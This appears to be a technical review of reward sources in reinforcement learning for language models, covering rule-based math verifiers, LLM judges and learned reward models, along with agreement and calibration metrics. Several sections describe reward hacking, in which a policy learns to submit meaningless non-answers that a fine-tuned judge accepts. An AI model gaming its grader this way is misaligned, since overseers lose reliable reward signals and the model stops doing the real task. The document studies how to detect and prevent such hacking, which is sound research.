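# Comparing and calibrating verifier, LLM-judge and learned rewards in reinforcement learning

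## The kinds of reward and how their verdicts are compared

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the *reward*, the model in training is the *policy*, and one answer (or, in a longer task, one full sequence of actions) is a *rollout*.

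Most rewards come from one of three sources. A *verifier* is a program that checks a rollout using fixed rules, unit tests or the final state of an environment. An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads a rollout and judges whether it is correct or good. A *learned reward model* is a model trained on labels or human preferences to give a rollout a numerical score. These sources often disagree about the same rollout, and they make different kinds of mistakes. The policy learns whatever earns a high reward, including behavior rewarded by mistake, so anyone choosing a source needs to know how often it is wrong and in which direction.

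### What each source sees

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of verifiers for mathematical reasoning, includes a trigonometry problem that shows the differences between the kinds of reward. The task is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The stored answer is π/4. A model answered 45°, which is correct because it is the same angle.

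A rule-based verifier ignores the reasoning in a rollout and compares only the final answer with a stored one, returning 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The stored answers and the comparison program together make up the *answer key*. Some of these programs do little more than match strings, while others parse mathematical notation and can match many answers that differ only in format. The rules returned 0 when comparing 45° with π/4. Recognizing that these are equal requires knowing that the question asks for an angle, and the program doesn't use the question.

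A *reference-based* LLM judge also gets the stored answer. The simpler of the two prompts that Huang and colleagues used gives the judge only the two final answers and tells it to end with a 1 if they are mathematically equivalent and a 0 if they are not. A small open model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family calculated that 45 × π/180 = π/4 and returned 1. Matching one angle written in two notations is much easier than solving the problem, which this judge did not have to do.

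A *reference-free* judge grades a response without a stored answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show their judge the problem and the whole response and ask, "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" The options are "correct" and "incorrect", and the judge writes no explanation. The reward is the probability it assigns to "correct", perhaps 0.9 for our example answer of 45°. Such a judge works on problems that have no answer key, but its accuracy is limited by its own knowledge of the subject, here trigonometry.

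A learned reward model usually gets the same input as the reference-free judge but is trained differently. The traditional kind learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. Training fits a score r so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. A score of 3.2 for the 45° answer therefore means very little unless it is compared with another score for the same problem.

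Other reward models learn from verdicts of right and wrong. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one for software repair that reads the full record of an attempt, without running any code, and outputs YES or NO. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the summed probabilities of YES and NO. The same design could also be used outside software, for example to assess trigonometry solutions. Such a model differs little from an LLM judge, except that it was trained for the job.

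### From rewards to an update

Many of the training runs in this field use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, say eight. The source scores all of them. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

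The algorithm makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far one step can go. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt, rather than with a separate model's prediction of how good the answer should be.

This means that one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every answer in the group. Suppose three of eight answers to the trigonometry problem are correct, and one of the three is written as 45°. If all eight were marked correctly, each correct answer would have an advantage of about +1.29. But the rule-based verifier rejects the 45° answer, so its advantage drops to −0.58 and the policy becomes less likely to repeat a correct solution. The other two correct answers rise to +1.73 because fewer answers are marked correct.

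If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe three popular algorithms by how they treat the standard deviation of the rewards, which is largest when the group splits evenly between right and wrong. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They object that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

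The choice also affects how much the size of a score matters. Under GRPO, doubling every reward in a group or adding a constant to all of them leaves the advantages unchanged. Under Dr. GRPO, a reward gap of 0.7 between two answers pushes the policy seven times as hard as a gap of 0.1, so a reward source with an arbitrary scale is more of a problem.

### Counting errors

Measuring how good a source is requires a *reference label* for each answer, which is a verdict treated as the standard, such as an expert's. For example, suppose a verifier checks 10,000 answers, half of them correct, and accepts 86% of the correct ones and 0.5% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented but realistic. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers in mathematics accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct.

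| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 4,300 | 25 | 4,325 |
| Verifier rejects | 700 | 4,975 | 5,675 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The first three measures each use only one column. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the source accepts, here 4,300 of 5,000, or 86%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 14%. The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 25 of 5,000, or 0.5%. The *Youden index* is one minus the sum of the two error rates, which gives 0.855. A perfect source has an index of 1, while a source that accepts everything or decides by coin flip has an index of 0.

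*Precision* runs along the top row instead. Of the 4,325 answers that the verifier accepts, 4,300 are correct, so precision is 99.4%.

*Raw agreement* is the share of all answers on which the verifier and the label match: (4,300 + 4,975) / 10,000, or 92.75%. Some of that would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

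*Beyond kappa* describes expected agreement as the agreement two raters would reach if they kept their acceptance rates but judged independently. It is the product of their acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates. The verifier accepts 43.25% of answers and 50% are labelled correct, so expected agreement is 0.4325 × 0.5 + 0.5675 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9275 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.855. Kappa equals the Youden index whenever exactly half the answers are correct, as they are here.

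A hypothetical LLM judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its Youden index is 0.90, slightly higher than the verifier's. It correctly classifies 95% of the 10,000 answers above, compared with 92.75% for the verifier.

On a harder set of problems, only a tenth of the answers are correct, so there are 1,000 correct answers and 9,000 wrong ones. The judge is still right 95% of the time. The verifier is now right 98.2% of the time, because its main weakness is rejecting correct answers and this set has fewer of them. The judge accepts 950 correct answers and 450 wrong ones, so its precision falls from 95% to 68%, while the verifier's falls only from 99.4% to 95%. Ranking the two by accuracy would favor the judge on the first set and the verifier on the second, although neither has changed.

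The change is in the *base rate*, the share of correct answers in the set. Precision, agreement and kappa all depend on it, but recall, the two error rates and the Youden index do not, because they are calculated from rates measured separately on correct and wrong answers. In practice these four measures can change too, since harder problems may bring answers that are harder to check, but in that case the source's performance has actually changed.

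### Scores that are meant as probabilities

A reference-free judge or a learned reward model returns a score. Applying a threshold to the scores is enough to fill in the table above, but it discards information. Two other properties of the scores matter, and they are easy to confuse.

One is ranking, measured by *AUROC* (AUC in some papers), the chance that the source scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. For a source that only returns 0 or 1, AUROC equals (1 + Youden index) / 2, so our verifier has an AUROC of 0.93.

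The other is *calibration*. A source is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, for instance ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

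A toy source with only two scores shows the difference. It gives 0.95 to 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.75 to another 50, of which 5 are correct. It ranks the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its scores are very poor as probabilities, because an answer scored 0.75 is correct only one time in ten. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.65, which average to an ECE of 0.35.

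*Platt scaling* corrects the calibration by fitting a two-parameter curve from scores to probabilities, using a modest number of labelled answers. In the version that Agnihotri and Kapoor use, the new score is σ(a · logit(p) + b), where p is the old score and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The parameter b moves all the scores up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. For the toy source, a = 2.38 and b = −4.81 turn 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.75 into 0.10, which brings the ECE to zero. As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so the answers keep their order and the AUROC stays at exactly 0.90. Because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, a source can rank answers well even when the score values are badly calibrated.

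With real reward sources too, ECE can change substantially while AUROC barely moves. Agnihotri and Kapoor had a language model estimate whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were correct. A fit on 100 labelled solutions reduced the ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 and left the AUROC at 0.940. Shum and colleagues trained several versions of their software reward model, varying only the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. On attempts by one coding model, the AUROC ranged only from 0.778 to 0.805, while the ECE ranged from 0.080 to 0.349.

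Reward models that learn from preference pairs are the extreme case, because nothing in their training ties a score to how often answers with that score are correct. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid function σ to one such model's raw scores, the average predicted probability of correctness was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

A low ECE does not by itself make a reward source useful. Suppose half the answers are correct, and a source ignores the answer and always returns the base rate of 0.5. All the answers land in one bin, where the average score and the share of correct answers are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. The source is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to tell one answer from another. In GRPO it would give every answer an advantage of zero.

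The *Brier score* detects this. It is the average squared difference between the reward's score and the true label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

| Toy example, half the answers correct | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores, 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| The same source after Platt scaling | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Constant guess of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

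Before the repair, the source that ranks well has a worse Brier score than the constant guess, but afterwards its score is far better. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a source gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct, the expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest when the source reports p = q. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but base their comparisons on the Brier score and log-loss, another proper rule, because almost any source can reach a low ECE after a fit.

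Calibration, like precision, depends on both the source and the set of answers it scores. The repaired toy source gives a score of 0.90 to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If only 10 of 100 answers are correct, it gives that score to 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so an answer scored 0.90 has only a 0.50 chance of being correct. A source calibrated on easy problems can therefore be badly overconfident on hard ones, even if it ranks answers just as well.

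### Two sources on the same answers

Often there is no reference label, only a count of how often two sources agree. Suppose the verifier from the earlier example (which accepts 86% of correct answers and 0.5% of wrong ones) and the judge (95% and 5%) make independent errors given correctness. Among correct answers, the judge is then equally likely to err whether or not the verifier does, and the same holds among wrong answers. The expected counts for 10,000 answers can then be found by multiplication.

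| | Half correct | A tenth correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 4,086 | 819 |
| Only the verifier accepts | 239 | 86 |
| Only the judge accepts | 914 | 581 |
| Both reject | 4,761 | 8,514 |
| Raw agreement | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.68 |

From the first column to the second, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, although the two sources are the same in both. They agree on 82.4% of correct answers, since the verifier rejects many that the judge accepts, and on 94.6% of wrong answers. Raw agreement is the average of these two figures weighted by the base rate, so it rises as correct answers become rarer. Kappa falls because two sources that both reject most answers will often agree by chance, which leaves less room for agreement beyond chance. At a base rate of 1%, raw agreement is 94.4% and kappa is only 0.21.

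Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, which medical statisticians have long known as the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners gave the same verdict on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). In the original data, 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the shared verdicts into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77 without changing the agreement rate. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a case where agreement is high and kappa is below zero. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that, besides prevalence, large differences in how accurately the raters classify each outcome can produce the same effect. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, and the kappa on one set of problems is a poor guide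 to the kappa on another.

The assumption of independent errors may also be wrong, since a strangely formatted answer may well mislead both the verifier and the judge. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the verifier also rejects every correct answer that the judge rejects, and the judge also accepts every wrong answer that the verifier accepts. With half the answers correct, this overlap raises agreement from 88.5% to 93.3% and kappa from 0.77 to 0.87, although neither source has become more accurate. In the extreme case, two copies of the verifier agree on every answer, with a kappa of 1, yet each rejects 14% of the correct answers.

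Agreement is also symmetrical. If the judge and the verifier swapped error rates, the agreement rate and kappa would stay the same, so neither can be used to tell which source is better or which is right about a particular answer. That takes a reference label, which also needs checking. Huang and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had two people judge 1,000 of the same answers. Kappa between the model and the people was 0.93, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.98. That is about as good as labels of this kind get, but an F1 score of 0.98 still means roughly four disagreements for every hundred answers that both accept. Mistakes in such labels could therefore account for much of a measured false-accept rate of 0.5%.

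## Mathematics with a reference answer: rule-based checkers and LLM judges

When a maths problem has a stored answer, either a rule-based checker or an LLM judge can check whether the policy's final answer is equivalent to it. Huang and colleagues compared the two on a fixed set of labelled answers and then as rewards in training. The two comparisons gave different results. Fine-tuning one judge improved its performance on the fixed set, but training collapsed when that judge provided the reward.

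### How many correct answers the rules reject

The fixed set contains 8,000 responses. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two responses to each problem from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o provided the reference labels.

They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of the strongest of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was close to perfect for all three, but recall was not:

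| Recall of each checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Math (parses notation) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Math-Verify (parses notation) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The 86% average that Huang and colleagues report matches the first row. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker they used in their training runs, averages 0.93. So parsing the notation instead of matching strings roughly halves the false-reject rate, from 14% to 7%. Even the better checkers reject more than a tenth of correct answers on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets.

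Recall also depends on which model wrote the answers. Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from models that reason at length, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues think this is because strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and can take more forms. If so, a checker's recall can fall during training as the policy improves. The three rule-based checkers had much lower recall outside mathematics, between 0.35 and 0.58 on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

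### Why equivalent answers fail

Some rejections come from gaps in the checker's mathematics. One problem asks for the number of points where the diagonals of a convex n-sided polygon intersect, if no three meet at one point. The stored answer is the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and a model answered n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. These are equal, but a program can only match them if someone has written a rule for binomial notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives more mundane cases. Math-Verify failed to match −4ni with −4in, where the imaginary unit was also typeset differently. It also failed to match two equal infinite products, because one used the index n and the other m, and the stored answer began with a few words of English.

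Checkers also reject correct answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures these errors without a judge or human labels. It rewrites 4,990 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection of a rewrite is a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify in its default configuration accepted 79.9%, and 93% of its mistakes involved whitespace or punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer.

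A simple string normalizer scored highest in Xin's test, whereas string matching came last in the test by Huang and colleagues. The mix of answers probably explains most of this difference. More than half of the rewrites on which Xin scored the normalizer changed only whitespace or punctuation, which such a program strips out, while a strong policy's answers differ from the key in notation. Xin points out that real outputs don't contain her rewrites in equal proportions, so her 79.9% is a poor estimate of Math-Verify's recall in training. Her breakdown is still a good list of things to fix.

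She also found a pattern of false accepts that an average would not have revealed. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites. If the training code gives a crash a reward of 0, those are false rejects too.

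### Having a judge recheck the rejections

On the four mathematics datasets, the rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so most of their mistakes are among the answers they reject. This suggests a *cascade* (Huang and colleagues call it a hybrid verifier). The rules check every answer first, and an LLM judge checks only those they reject, so it cannot overturn an acceptance. If the judge finds a rejected answer equivalent to the reference, the reward is 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions another mathematics study that used the same arrangement.

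The answers that the rule-based checker rejects are hard to judge. Only about one in six of them was correct, so random guessing had a precision of 0.17. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the judge that Huang and colleagues chose for their main run, had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49 on these answers, which are a small part of the data. On DeepScaleR, adding this judge raised the recall of the whole system from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered its precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

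The same judge had a recall of only 0.774 when used alone on all the answers, well below that of the rules. Small models sometimes reason too long about an easy comparison and change a correct verdict to a wrong one. The cascade has a higher recall than either the rules or the judge alone because the rules settle most of the easy comparisons before they reach the judge.

In the training test, Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, using 1,024 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt, and changed only the reward between runs. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the cascade. The judge added 25.7% to the training time, but training for longer with Math-Verify alone did not raise the score to the cascade's level.

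A difference of 2.3 points is not conclusive, because each figure comes from the best checkpoint of one run and more than a third of the gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the score rose only from 92.8 to 93.3. The evidence is stronger because scores also rose on other data with a different judge, general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group had fine-tuned to check answers. With this judge, the average rose from 58.7 to 60.6 after training on Skywork-OR1. After training on WebInstruct-Verified, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 41.4 to 45.0. This gain is larger than either gain in the averages, and it came on the dataset where Math-Verify's recall was only 0.47, as one would expect if false rejects were limiting the policy's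 learning.

### The more accurate judge that failed

To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model from their main run for the task. They collected eight responses to each of 1,000 problems, had GPT-4o label them, sampled verdicts from the small model, and kept the roughly 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o. On the answers that the rules reject, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

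To check whether the training reward still reflected correct answers, they sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. The training reward and the GPT-4o reward moved together for about 450 steps. Then the training reward rose sharply, and the GPT-4o reward later fell sharply. The policy had largely stopped solving problems and was submitting meaningless answers, which the judge used in training accepted as equivalent to the reference answers.

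The best checkpoint of this run scored 55.6, hardly better than the rules alone, and even that score overstates how well the run went because it ignores the collapse. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged after about 400 steps, and the best score was 55.5, below the 58.7 reached with the rules. On WebInstruct-Verified, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy finished at 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly worse than its 36.4 before any training.

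Nobody could have predicted this from the fixed set, because it contains only genuine attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues therefore built another test from 471 problems and 13 kinds of non-answer, meaning text that doesn't attempt the problem. The table shows the results alongside those of the other tests. Precision and recall are for the answers that Math-Verify rejected, and the last column is the benchmark average after training on DeepScaleR.

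| Judge added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Non-answers accepted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning alone can't explain the reward hacking, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and Huang and colleagues report no reward hacking with it. General-verifier has much higher recall than the weakest judge in the table, but this brought no visible improvement. The rules handle most cases on this dataset, so the recall of the whole cascade differs much less between these two judges, 0.987 against 0.968.

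The original model accepts many non-answers (12.3% in the second row), yet nothing went wrong in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness. If they are right, a training run without problems is little evidence that the same model would be safe to use with a stronger policy.

One plausible reason fine-tuning made the judge easier to fool is that every response in the training data was a real attempt by a strong model, so the judge was never trained to reject something that wasn't an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They found the same kind of collapse in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf judge almost fifty times larger. They then trained judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 in which the response contained no solution and the label was "no".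 These judges accepted almost none of the meaningless answers in the tests.

In that study, agreement on normal responses did not show which judge was safe against meaningless answers. On 2,500 normal responses, the 7B version of the new judge had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o, and on 500 of them it had a kappa of 0.90 with human graders. An earlier judge, trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, also had a kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o, but on one benchmark it accepted a common type of meaningless answer more than 10% of the time.

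A difference in prompts may also help explain the failed run, though Huang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. In their tests, the original judge saw only the two answers and was told to return 0 if the policy's answer was nonsensical. The fine-tuned judge also saw the question and had no such instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt makes judges accept far fewer meaningless answers. If Huang and colleagues used these prompts in training too, part of the difference between the two runs may come from the prompts rather than the fine-tuning.

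Prompts may also explain why the two studies got very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. The model accepted 1.2% of the non-answers in the test by Huang and colleagues, but about half of the meaningless answers on one of the benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used. The two teams used different non-answers too, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the prompts. The acceptance rate depends on both the model and its prompt, so anyone who changes the prompt needs to measure it again.

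### Judges that write no reasoning

All the judges in the table above are *generative*, meaning they write out some reasoning and then a verdict. A *discriminative* judge outputs the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested two discriminative judges from the xVerify family, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the non-answers, respectively.

They then repeated the DeepScaleR training run with the 3B model in the cascade. The training reward and the GPT-4o reward differed by less than 0.004 at all seven checkpoints they list (0.5555 and 0.5527 at step 550, for example). There was no collapse, and the AIME 2024 score reached 21.7 at the end.

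They suggest two reasons. First, a generative judge conditions its verdict on text it has just written, which a misleading answer can steer, while a discriminative judge has no such intermediate step. Second, training a model only to separate correct from incorrect answers teaches it to ignore surface features, whereas a model that learns to produce whole explanations can pick up accidental associations between style and correctness. The first reason fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably protect a judge and sometimes makes things worse.

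The training run is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the xVerify model in it was twice the size of the judge that failed, had different training data and was more accurate to begin with. Any of these differences could also explain its success. The smaller xVerify model provides better evidence. It has a third of the failed judge's parameters, and on the answers that the rules reject, it has the same recall (0.62) and slightly higher precision (0.79 against 0.73). Yet it accepts 0.1% of non-answers, compared with 18.8% for the failed judge. Size and ordinary accuracy can't explain that gap, though training data still might.

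The AIME score doesn't show that xVerify trains a better policy either. xVerify's lead of 1.3 points over the original cascade means little, because the score fell from 18.6 to 16.2 between steps 300 and 400 of the same run before rising again. Huang and colleagues report no other benchmark for this run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a smaller policy, which again exploited the fine-tuned judge more often than the original judge and never exploited an xVerify model. However, they saw this only when they had planted non-answers in the policy before training.

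### When the answers are hard to compare

The problems so far mostly have short answers, while Aggarwal and colleagues work with answers that are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. To find out whether Math-Verify or o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is more reliable on these, they sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people labelled each answer, and the 168 on which both people agreed became a benchmark called Principia VerifyBench.

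The human labels matched o3 in 94% of cases and Math-Verify in 6%. The set contains only cases where the two disagree, so the 6% does not measure Math-Verify's general accuracy. When they differ on answers like these, o3 is more likely to be right.

Working backwards from the precision and recall figures shows that Math-Verify rejected 75 of the 168 answers, 70 of which were correct, and accepted the other 93, only 5 of which were correct. The wrong rejections are a familiar problem, but the 88 wrong acceptances are surprising given the 99% precision on simpler answers. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so these counts don't show how common wrong acceptances are. Such errors still matter for the cascade, because its judge only checks answers that the rules reject and so can't correct them.

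Aggarwal and colleagues report results for nine LLM judges on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, matched the human labels most often, at 95.2%. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, matched them 92.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for general-verifier. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-4B with three of the reward sources, on DeepScaleR and on their own Principia Collection, in which every answer is a complex mathematical object. The last two columns give the average score over their benchmarks, which was 13.31 for the untrained model.

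| Reward source | Matches human labels on disputed answers | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

On DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers, the choice of reward source changes the result by less than two points. On Principia, it determines whether training improves the policy. With general-verifier, the policy ended up worse than it started, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5 to 0.42.

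Aggarwal and colleagues' conclusion that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training seems too strong. Getting 17% of disputed cases wrong is more than a slight imperfection, and the direction of the errors may matter more than their number. On the benchmark, general-verifier's recall was 93%, about as high as o3's, but its precision was only 83%, so it accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected correct ones. Math-Verify disagreed with people far more often on the disputed cases, yet training with it still produced a small improvement. A policy that almost completely loses the ability to solve competition problems looks more like one that has learned to exploit its judge than one that has learned slowly from a noisy reward. The final scores aren't enough to tell which happened; that would require tracking a second reward through the run, like the one Huang and colleagues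 got from GPT-4o.

GPT-OSS-120B succeeded as a judge, but it also wrote the stored answers for the Principia Collection, by majority vote over eight attempts, and decided which of those attempts were equivalent. The policy was therefore learning to match GPT-OSS-120B's answers, with the same model judging whether they matched. This can't explain away the improvement, because the policy also improved on AIME, a human-written competition whose answers are whole numbers. But it is unclear how much a different judge of equal accuracy would have helped.

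### What the judge is shown

A reference-based judge can receive only the policy's final answer or the whole response. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 3,989 questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each question comes with a reference answer, a response and a human label, and the responses average more than 4,500 tokens. The paper also compared limiting the judge's output to 8 tokens with allowing about 4,000.

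Judges that reason before giving a verdict, including general-verifier and the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, produced no valid verdicts under the 8-token limit when they read whole responses. A team that caps the output to save money could lose its reward signal without noticing.

With reasoning allowed, the fine-tuned judge accepted 94.0% of correct responses when given only the final answer and 86.4% when given the full response. In contrast, the largest xVerify model, with 8 tokens of output, was more accurate with the full response (91.0%) than with only the final answer (89.1%). A full response can clear up an ambiguous final answer, but it also contains thousands of tokens of abandoned ideas, and no format seems to suit every judge.

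Mathematics was the hardest subject for xVerify. Its four models were right about 79% to 83% of the time, against 92% to 94% in physics, and their recall was only 54% to 65%. (Li and colleagues seem to have swapped the recall figures of two of these models between their tables, but the range is the same either way.) The 3B model had a recall of 57%, whereas in the data of Huang and colleagues the same model, used without the rules, had a recall between 93% and 99%. The two studies differ in their problems, prompts and source of labels, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. But a recall of 95% on a published benchmark does not guarantee a similar recall on a new set of problems.

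Li and colleagues recommend a different cascade, in which a general LLM first filters answers coarsely and a specialized verifier then checks the ones it accepts. Requiring both models to accept an answer favors precision, whereas the cascade of Huang and colleagues favors recall because one acceptance is enough.

### GPT-4o as the standard

Much of this evidence depends on GPT-4o, which is itself an LLM judge. Huang and colleagues used it to label the fixed set, select the data for the fine-tuned judge and supply the second reward during training. The fine-tuned judge's improvement on the fixed set therefore partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4o.

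The kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and people was measured on ordinary responses, so it has the same weakness as the kappa figures above. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o also accepts some meaningless answers, in the worst cases about a third of the time. It did reject those that appeared in the failed run, since the reward it gave fell. But if a policy found an answer that fooled both xVerify and GPT-4o, their rewards would still match. A gap below 0.004 therefore shows that the two judges gave almost the same average reward, but doesn't prove that the reward was right. False accepts and false rejects can also cancel in an average.

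The main findings hold despite this objection. The collapse appears in benchmark scores as well as in GPT-4o's verdicts. Xin demonstrated false rejects without a judge, and Aggarwal and colleagues did so with human labels. The small differences are less certain. A precision of 0.73 against 0.68, measured on a selection of difficult answers, could shift noticeably with another labeller.

GPT-4o also can't detect a mistake in the answer key, because its task was to compare the policy's answer with the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the rules, the judge and GPT-4o will all reject a correct solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that model-based verifiers depend on a trusted key just as programs do. Finding such errors requires a person or model to solve the problem independently, which is closer to judging without a reference answer.

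The other limitation is scale. The policies that Huang and colleagues and Aggarwal and colleagues trained in these comparisons have 4 to 7 billion parameters, and most of the judges are small models from 2025. Stronger judges should be harder to fool, but stronger policies should be better at finding what still fools them, and the mathematics studies don't show which effect is larger. Outside mathematics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training judges with a panel of reference models on medical and science questions. The stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts. During training with this judge, the policy newly earned credit for some criteria, and the panel found that it had not met 15% to 28% of them. That share neither grew nor disappeared over the run.

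## Mathematics without a reference answer: a calibrated judge against the answer key

A rule-based checker or a reference-based judge can only score problems that someone has already solved. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same small policy separately with an answer key and with a judge that saw only the problem and the response. The two resulting policies were almost equally good. On problems that the policy usually failed, the judge seemed to do somewhat worse than the key.

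### From a question to a probability

The judge is FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter model that the two researchers' company, FuturixAI, built on Qwen3.8-27B. After the judge reads a problem, a response and a question with a fixed list of options, a trained output layer turns its internal state into a probability for each option. FuturixAI trained it for general decision-making rather than on reward-model data.

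Language models tend to favor an option because of its place in a list, so the judge gets the question about the final answer twice, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first. The reward uses the average of the two probabilities.

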